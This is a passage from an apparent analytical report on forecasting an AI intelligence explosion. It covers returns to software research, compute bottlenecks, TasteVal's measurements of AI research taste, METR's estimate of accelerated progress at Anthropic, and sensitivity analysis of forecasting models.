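where g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power and staff, and s is the share of research spending that goes on computing power. For OpenAI since late 2022, they put g_K at 1.3 a year, g_L at 0.85 and s at about 0.67. (These are continuous rates, so 1.1 a year means growing threefold.) With their g_A of 1.1, the formula gives an r of 0.96, just below the threshold.

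That result depends heavily on g_A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5x a year for small training runs to 10x a year for the whole development process. The next table puts several rates into the formula and uses each one as the starting pace of the explosion, with β at 1.01.

| Software progress per year | r | Wait until A is infinite |
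|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.95 | never |
| 3.5x | 1.09 | 9 years |
| 6.3x (doubles every 4.5 months) | 1.6 | 11 months |
| 10x | 2.0 | 5 months |

Faster software progress shortens the forecast time to an intelligence explosion in two ways, because it raises both the starting pace and the estimate of r, the returns to software research. A forecaster who updates only the starting pace, or takes the two values from different studies, may be combining inconsistent numbers.

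Chan and colleagues describe further reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates. If past software progress depended partly on growth in computing power, the estimates are too high for an explosion in which computing power stays roughly fixed. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train an AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently it runs. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

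### Averages and doubling times

To illustrate how uncertainty about r affects the forecast, Li and colleagues turned the interval from 0.727 to 2.094 into a probability distribution. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The mean wait is infinite, as it was in the population model when ε could be close to 0. Including the 26% of cases in which the explosion never comes raises the median to about 27 months. A forecaster can still report a median or the probability of an explosion by some date, but not a meaningful expected date.

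Even if r were known exactly, the date would depend on what "doubles every 4.5 months" means. Li and colleagues distinguish three meanings, which give the following waits when ε is 0.39.

| Meaning of a 4.5-month doubling time | Wait until A is infinite |
|---|---|
| at its initial speed, A would gain 100% in 4.5 months | 11.5 months |
| at its initial growth rate, A would double in 4.5 months | 16.7 months |
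| the first doubling really takes 4.5 months | 19.0 months |

The last two differ because growth accelerates during the first doubling, which takes 3.9 months in the middle row. Chan and colleagues used the meaning in the last row, so their 17 months is the time until progress is ten times as fast, and modeled progress becomes infinite two months later. The middle row also rounds to 17 by coincidence.

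Li and colleagues also replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times. The 90% range for the wait is 15.5 to 17.9 months if each improvement raises software quality by 1%, and 9.7 to 31.9 months if each doubles it. The precision of a forecast therefore depends a good deal on the size of a typical improvement, which has no direct counterpart in the data.

### The starting pace, delays and parallel work

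The 17-month calculation assumes that progress at the moment of full automation is as fast as it is today. But Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. In their equation, a thousandfold increase in labour with a λ of 1.40 makes progress about 16,000 times as fast, so A would become infinite in less than an hour.

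Software progress may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up and coordinating their work. Better coordination has usually kept up with the number of researchers, but it may not if that number suddenly grows a thousandfold. Economists developed and tested the kind of equation used in these models on research inputs and productivity that grew by a few per cent a year. The starting pace of progress is therefore another untested number, and the predicted wait for an intelligence explosion is inversely proportional to it.

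A delay between finding an improvement and using it changes the result in a different way. Suppose that research labour depends on A as it was D months ago, because the company needs that long to train and deploy each new AI. This is the kind of delay that, as Li and colleagues proved, prevents A from becoming infinite, however high r is. Writing B for A^β, the equation becomes

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

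where C is a constant. The right side contains only values of B from at least D months earlier. These are finite, so B can grow by only a finite amount in the next D months, and the same argument applies to every later period.

A short delay keeps A from becoming infinite in finite time, but growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a millionfold gain becomes a trillionfold gain in that time. In a numerical solution, a thousandfold gain takes about 33 months, roughly twice the 16 months it takes without the delay.

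Chan and colleagues consider three months realistic for a large training run, although companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained. The proof requires the delay to apply to all feedback, so it doesn't cover a company that can use some improvements immediately. Ord also examines the time between rounds of research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### Whether labour can replace computing power

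The equation so far omits the computing power that experiments need. In a software-only explosion, the number of researchers grows while the number of chips hardly changes. The consequences depend on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power, and an explosion still requires r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share in research must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, computing power eventually limits research effort however many AI researchers there are, so an explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly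 implausible, since human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

The middle case is enough to reverse the result of Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill put computing power's share at about two thirds, after some adjustments to OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. Labour's share is then one third, which lowers the central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. An r of 1.386 would stay above 1 only if labour's share were above 72%.

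To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded when computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If labour and computing power are good substitutes, a company should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and analysed them in two ways.

| | What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
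|---|---|---|---|
| First specification | computing power of any kind | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Second specification | experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The first estimate means labour can easily replace computing power. The second is indistinguishable from zero (the model does not allow a negative σ), which means extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing power has become much cheaper, while the largest models have grown so fast that an experiment near their size has become more expensive relative to wages.

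Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An incorrect ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

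The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data since 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike the first estimate, is below the threshold.

A σ slightly below 1 may matter little in practice. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calculated that, with a σ of 0.83 and fixed computing power, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up software progress by at most about 30x. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 4x for a σ of 0.67 and about 300x for Whitfill and Wu's 0.89. Progress 30 times as fast would compress years into months, so it would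 count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition while it lasted, even though A never becomes infinite.

Readers of the essay objected that the ratio of labour to computing power has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against values of σ much below 0.83, but less so if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. A commenter on the first version of Whitfill and Wu's paper, however, worried that σ may not stay constant as the industry grows, and Whitfill and Wu agreed. An explosion would involve far more research labour than any company has used, so a σ estimated from past budgets may not apply to it.

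The choice between the two specifications therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test, which favours the second specification. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and more research could improve these methods. If a company could learn from runs a thousandth of the full size, it could do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But a single improvement of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because the extrapolation would have to keep getting better as models grow.

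### Partial automation and wider loops

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derived a more general condition for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. The product of r and two other quantities has to exceed 1. The first is how much an improvement in AI raises research effort, and the second is how much an improvement in algorithms raises AI capabilities.

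Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that an intelligence explosion would require each additional point to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reported uplift, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, although they think this figure has been rising. Over 15 points, about a year of progress at the current pace, 9% compounds to 3.6x and 15% to 8.1x. On these figures, the feedback loop is well short of the threshold. But the threshold also depends on r, the returns to research. If r were about 1.6 times as high as they assume, 9% would already be enough.

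An acceleration could also start and then stop. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, especially where a company can easily check the result. If two processes both use computing power and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the other soon accounts for most of the computing power used. Some gains are also limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

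An r below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion either, because AI can also improve things other than software. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study several linked feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the model puts the strength of each link in a matrix, and progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the links' combined strength, is above 1.

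Suppose that 1% more software quality raises monthly software progress by 0.7%. Software's percentage growth then slows if it depends on software alone, because the figure would have to exceed 1% for growth to accelerate. Now suppose that the same is true of hardware, and that 1% more of either also raises progress in the other by 0.4%. If both grow together, the total effect is 1.1%, so both accelerate. Chan and colleagues report the paper's conclusion that sufficiently fast automation of both kinds of research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The loop through hardware would be slower, however, because companies still have to build factories and chips.

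### Measuring the constants

Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have got most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that experiments would now help more. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and counting the improvements each group finds, which would directly test how far labour can replace computing power. They also suggest checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs still help in larger ones, which bears on the choice between Whitfill and Wu's specifications. They would also like to know how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. They don't expect experiments to settle the matter, since testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model.

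The essay *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic because, for the next year or two, experiments would have to use AI that can't do all of AI research. The returns to such an AI's work could diminish even if a more capable AI that could do all of the research would cause an intelligence explosion. A low measured r would therefore not show that r stays low after full automation. This seriously limits any test of r itself, but matters less for the experiments on computing power, which need only human researchers.

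Some of the missing numbers could be obtained without experiments. To calculate the growth of research effort, and from it r, outsiders need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these, the input that would grow fastest in an intelligence explosion.

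## Two measurements from October 2026 compared with the AI Futures Model

In autumn 2026, researchers measured two quantities that the AI Futures Project had had to estimate. P-Zero Research tested how quickly AI's research taste improves, which is an input to the AI Futures Model. METR estimated how much faster AI progress at Anthropic had become, which the model calculates as an output. Both figures were higher than the forecasters had assumed. The forecasters can replace their guess for the input with the measured value, but a measured output can show that the model is wrong without showing which parameter to change.

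### How TasteVal measures research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) contains eight tasks that resemble the work of AI companies, such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published a similar one. The task is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible.

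Jaffe and Sherburn separate taste from coding ability by dividing the work between two AIs. The AI under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, but can't write or run experiment code. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports back. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same budget and the same coding AI, but they weren't allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task is used as the standard.

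Jaffe and Sherburn then measured taste as compute saved. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and an AI reaches it in 20, the AI has a compute multiplier of 2x. The AI Futures Model requires this kind of number because it multiplies taste by the rate of experiments. Older AIs scored too far below the experts for a direct comparison, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and multiplied the ratios together.

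They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts per task. The multiplier rose from 0.03x for GPT-4 to 2.3x for Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x). It doubled every 14 months until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and every 3.0 months after that.

Faster general progress explains only a small part of this change. Taste has also improved much more per point of general capability since GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8).

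### Putting the measured rate into the model

Taste in the AI Futures Model doubles about every 8 ECI points with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this value with their own figure of 4.6 points and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | August parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
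| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The 51% shows that Kokotajlo's value was almost exactly on the borderline for a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate. That is why replacing it has such a large effect. If 8 points per doubling is the borderline, the model's equation for software progress implies that each doubling of research speed takes

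2^(x/8 − 1)

times as long as the one before, where x is the number of ECI points per doubling of taste.

| ECI points per doubling of taste | Time for each doubling of research speed |
|---|---|
| 3.1 (low end of the interval) | 35% shorter than the last |
| 4.6 (central estimate) | 25% shorter |
| 8 (Kokotajlo, August) | the same |
| 8.8 (high end of the interval) | 7% longer |
| 15.7 (before December 2025) | 95% longer |

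The measured interval therefore includes both strong acceleration and a slight slowdown. The choice of period matters even more, because the older rate would rule out a taste-only singularity in a typical simulation.

Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations. They assume that the rate of improvement since December 2025 will continue, that it also applies to research at AI companies, and that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast. The most important unmeasured part is deciding which problems are worth solving, since TasteVal gives every participant the problem. If that skill improves more slowly, the extrapolated dates are too early.

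They also put their estimate into the model by Cunningham and colleagues. With existing uplift figures, that model's feedback loop was well below the threshold for an explosion. Adding experimental taste lifts it above the threshold for most of the plausible range of another constant, the return to researcher quality. But this requires that AI directs all experiments and that no research money goes to people. If human researchers still receive a third of the spending, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments account for more than about 30% of spending.

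### What the final scores show

TasteVal's second measure is the AI's final score relative to the best expert's, regardless of how much compute the AI used. This ratio has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant acceleration.

The two measures can differ because progress on a task usually slows as an attempt goes on. A slightly better method may reach the expert's score in half the time but finish only a little higher. At the rates since December 2025, the compute multiplier rises about 29-fold in the time it takes the final score to double.

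Compute saved is the right unit for the model's equation, but the final score is a reason for caution in applying it. An AI that quickly reaches results an expert could also reach saves a company a lot of chip time, but it may not be able to find improvements that experts would have missed. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 final submissions by the tested models, and it found no idea without a precedent in the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so this limit may come partly from the tasks or the 40-hour budget.

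The tasks are also unusually easy to check, because scoring is quick and has little noise. Researchers at AI companies often have to work out whether an idea has helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. The newer model's multiplier was 8 times the older one's with the scoring method visible and about 9 times with it hidden. Two models on four tasks are weak evidence, but they suggest that clean scoring inflates the level of the multiplier more than its growth.

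Some biases go the other way. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a human attempt $9,123, so a company could spend much more on the AI and perhaps get better results. Letting Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments raised its multiplier by a factor of 1.38, about as much as six weeks of progress at the recent rate, although the interval includes no gain. Separating the researcher from the coder seems to matter little, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it played both roles.

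### METR's estimate for Anthropic

TasteVal measures one link in the feedback loop on small tasks. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, looked at the combined result of all the links. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but Lorica notes that METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems was restricted.

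METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about method, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis.

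Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. TasteVal's trend lines give a similar figure. Before December 2025, they show a doubling every 15.7 ECI points and every 14 months, which implies that leading models gained about 13 points a year. Since then, they show a doubling every 4.6 points and every 3.0 months, which implies about 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. This rough calculation suggests that the acceleration across the industry is smaller than at Anthropic.

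METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. According to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, the redactions include the reasons for attributing the acceleration mostly to AI.

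Other figures from Anthropic are consistent with the estimate. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. But these numbers all come from one company's records, so a flaw in the records could affect all of them.

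The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

### From 2x to 1.7x

The AI Futures Model calculates how much AI speeds up progress, so the forecasters needed the part of METR's estimate that is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues put it at 1.7x. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. Using the benchmark estimate of 1.9 instead of 2 gives 1.72. The next table shows how the result depends on the total speedup and AI's share of the gain.

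| Total acceleration | AI responsible for 50% | AI responsible for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.24x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.20x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x (Anthropic's index) | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 2x | 1.50x | 1.80x |
| 3x | 2.00x | 2.60x |

In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026. The lower values in the table would have been much less surprising. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

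Greenblatt's rough formula, from the Redwood Research essay on Mythos, requires labour to be about 3.7 times as fast for an overall pace of 1.7x, and 5.3 times as fast for 2x. Cotra estimates that 2x requires labour to be around 10 times as fast. She allows for easy improvements running out sooner when research goes faster, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 12x.

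### The forecasters' response

Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They all now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the largest single influence on the change.

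They used several methods, most of them simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7x | February 2027 |
| research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| toy model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
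| speed-up reported by staff | mid-2028 |

The extrapolation of research taste gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The extrapolation based on ECI points gives December if the staff polls are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone is enough for a singularity.

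Extrapolations that leave out further acceleration from automation would tend to give dates that are too late, while those that rely on staff reports may give dates that are too early. As with the August anchors, several of the methods share data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The forecasters looked for errors in both the parameters and the equations, but reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is an error in how the model treats coding as AI gets close to the Automated Coder, which could explain the surprise. In the model's equations, with a middling value for the benefit of unlimited coding, research goes about twice as fast once coding is ten times as fast. By Greenblatt's formula, that is enough for an overall pace of 1.7x. So the August model could have been wrong about how fast coding had become, or about how much faster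 coding helps research.

Taste is another possible explanation. In the median simulation that matches 1.7x, AI already has the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is higher than the model usually predicts. TasteVal is a rough check on this, and the best model tested on it did better than the best experts. However, its tasks are easier to score than real research and don't include choosing which problem to work on.

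It matters which explanation is right because, in the model, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the later gains from faster coding more than those from better taste. A single figure of 1.7x is compatible with either explanation.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

The most detailed criticism came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. He thinks experiment compute is extremely likely to have grown faster than usual, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experiments to run.

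Greenblatt's formula shows how much this could matter. Throughout the table, total progress is twice as fast as before, and only the computing power for experiments varies.

| Computing power for experiments | Labour speed-up required | Pace from that labour speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| on trend | 5.3x | 2.0x |
| twice the trend | 3.0x | 1.55x |
| four times the trend | 1.7x | 1.2x |

If experiments had four times the usual computing power, AI's direct effect would be close to what Greenblatt had expected before the report. Separating this direct effect from the effect of extra computing power matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep raising its spending on experiments above trend for long. This is true even if the company bought the computing power in response to AI's help, in which case AI could still be said to have caused the acceleration.

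Tadepalli also doubts the large labour speed-ups that such calculations need. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental computing power before giving up its best models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power to keep using the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's calculation, this is equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast, which speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

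This is a better question than asking people how productive they feel, because it makes them consider what they would lose. But it concerns a different company and leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than 1.3x.

He also sees Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as evidence that AI assistance is not decisive, since the company's research-automation results look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. This evidence is weaker because, as he acknowledges, the gap between companies may be larger for their unreleased models than for the ones they sell.

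*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the benchmark scores also fit well with a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. If part of the gain was a one-off, a forecast that treats all of it as lasting faster growth will give dates that are too early. dprkay also notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

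Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that even people who doubt AI's role in the acceleration have to change their views. If AI didn't add much research labour, then the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. This strengthens the feedback loop's last link, from research effort to progress, and makes an intelligence explosion more likely. The argument assumes that staff and computing power for experiments grew as expected. If either grew much faster, as Tadepalli and dprkay suggest, that growth could explain the acceleration without any change in the constants.

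Davidson also thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, but doesn't rule out a limit that appears somewhat later. Tadepalli objects to a later step in the forecast, arguing that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and so can't show how soon an AI that excels at research would also outperform experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect.

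### Whether filtering tests the model

To get the February 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues kept the August model with all its parameter ranges, discarded the simulations that didn't match a speed-up of 1.7x in November, and looked at when the rest reached the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's simulations were at or above 1.7x, so filtering a set of 10,000 would leave fewer than 400.

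The 4% is a test of the model because the forecasters had fixed their distributions before METR published its estimate. If 1.7x is right, the August model did badly. The filtered date comes from refitting the model. Filtering changes which parameter values count as likely but keeps the equations, and it gives a date for any speed-up that at least some simulations reach. The forecasters use it to include the effects of further automation and to see which parameter values are plausible. They don't present it as a test, and they looked for structural errors separately.

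Refitting to a single number also barely constrains the growth rate. A simulation can reach a 1.7x speed-up in November by climbing slowly for years or by rising sharply within a few months. When the forecasters also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than the growth in a typical simulation that matches only the November figure.

We can see how much the earlier value matters by calculating when AI would make overall progress five times as fast, assuming that the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one) keeps doubling at the pace seen between May and November.

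| Speed-up in May 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Progress five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 2.1 months | April 2027 |
| 1.2x | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
| 1.4x | 7.4 months | May 2028 |

All three rows have the same 1.7x speed-up in November. The benchmark scores are consistent with a total acceleration anywhere between 1.1x and 2.9x, so we can hardly use them to determine whether AI's contribution six months earlier was 1.1x or 1.4x. The date is therefore still uncertain by more than a year.

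Filtering on exactly 1.7x also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose someone fully trusted the August model and gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x. Suppose also that an assessment like METR's had an 80% chance of reporting about 2x if the speed-up was at least 1.7x, and a 20% chance if it was smaller. By Bayes' rule, the report should raise the 4% to only 14%. If the 20% chance were 5% instead, the report should raise the 4% to 40%.

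Lifland and colleagues had good reason to move further than that, because they had never fully trusted the model. Someone who had given such a large speed-up a 25% chance would end up at 57%, even with the less reliable assessment. How far METR's estimate should change a forecast therefore depends largely on how much the forecaster trusted the August model.

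## How sensitivity analysis and out-of-sample checks can test a projection

Forecasters can test how far to trust a model without waiting for a surprise like METR's estimate. In a sensitivity analysis, they change the inputs or the equations and record how far the date moves, to learn which numbers it depends on. To find out whether those numbers are right, they need an out-of-sample check, which compares the model's projections with data that nobody used to fit it.

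### One input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the rest fixed. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) calls this a perfunctory test and says most published analyses still work this way.

Several inputs can be wrong at once. In the three-parameter uplift model, the wait for the Automated Coder is d × L, where d is the doubling time of the gain from AI and L is the number of doublings still needed. Raising d from 5 months to 7 adds 8.5 months to the wait. Lowering today's uplift from 2x to 1.2x adds 11.6 months. Making both changes adds almost 25 months instead of 20, because the slower pace also applies to the extra doublings.

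Changing one parameter at a time misses far more combinations in a large model than in a small one. If each of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters could take a low, middle or high value, there would be more than five million billion combinations, and this method would test 67 of them.

### Dividing the variance among the inputs

The next level varies all the inputs together, as a Monte Carlo simulation does, and works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each. The usual measure is the Sobol index. For an input x and a result y, the first-order index is

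S = V(E(y | x)) / V(y)

where V is the variance and E(y | x) is the average result for a given value of x. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020) puts this in plain English: S is the fraction by which the variance of y would fall, on average, if someone could fix x. A second measure, the total index, also counts the variance that x causes in combination with other inputs. Modellers use the first-order index to rank inputs and the total index to find inputs they can safely hold constant, as *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains.

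The two indices are equal exactly when x enters the formula as a separate term that is added to the rest (*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states the condition). The uplift formula multiplies its inputs, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(wait) = log(d) + log(L)

If d and L are independent, the variance of the left side is the sum of the variances of log(d) and log(L).

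Suppose a forecaster fixes the threshold at 20x and considers three doubling times equally likely, and likewise three values of today's uplift. The nine possible waits are as follows.

| Doubling time | Uplift today 4x | Uplift today 2x | Uplift today 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 9 months | 15 months | 23 months |
| 5 months | 13 months | 21 months | 33 months |
| 7 months | 19 months | 30 months | 46 months |

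With natural logarithms, the variance of log(d) is 0.080 and the variance of log(L) is 0.136, so the doubling time accounts for 37% of the combined variance and the number of doublings for 63%. On this logarithmic scale, learning the true doubling time would reduce the standard deviation by about a fifth, while learning today's uplift would reduce it by about two fifths. A forecaster with these ranges should therefore put more effort into measuring today's uplift than the doubling time.

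The threshold matters less than today's uplift. If thresholds of 12x, 20x and 32x are equally likely, the threshold accounts for 13% of the variance in L and today's uplift accounts for the rest.

If we measure the wait in months instead of taking its logarithm, the variance no longer splits completely into separate contributions from the two inputs. The doubling time accounts for 36% of the variance, the number of doublings for 59%, and their interaction for 5%.

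It also disappears if the inputs are not independent. Staff who overestimate today's uplift may also overestimate its growth, in which case both d and L are higher than estimated. With a correlation of 0.5 between log(d) and log(L), the variance of the logarithm of the wait is almost 50% larger than if they were independent. A simulation that draws d and L independently would therefore make the forecast look more certain than it is.

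### What the indices leave out

This kind of analysis cannot show whether its input ranges are right. The doubling time accounts for 37% of the variance because the values chosen for it were 3.5, 5 and 7 months. Someone else might choose 2, 5 and 20 months, taking the low value from the uncorrected Anthropic surveys and the high one from what METR's survey respondents expected. The doubling time would then account for 87% of the variance, and the advice about what to measure would be reversed.

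An input that the modeller holds constant gets a sensitivity index of exactly zero, however strongly the date depends on it. In the April 2025 simulations for *AI 2027*, α, the fraction by which each doubling was shorter than the last, would have had an index of zero for this reason. A low index can also depend on the rest of the model. For example, the share of labour in research hardly affects Kwa's dates because he expects computing power to grow quickly.

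### Changing the equations

The third level changes the form of the model. In his July 2026 estimate of uplift at Anthropic, Kwa began with the Cobb-Douglas equation

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

where Y is research output, q_n is the amount of code, q_o is everything else researchers produce, and β is the share of time they spend coding. With β at one half, the eightfold rise in code gives his figure of 2.8x for research output, since 8^0.5 is 2.8. A more general equation hardly moved that figure but spread his estimate for coding speed from 4.2x to 23x, which an analysis that varied only β would have missed.

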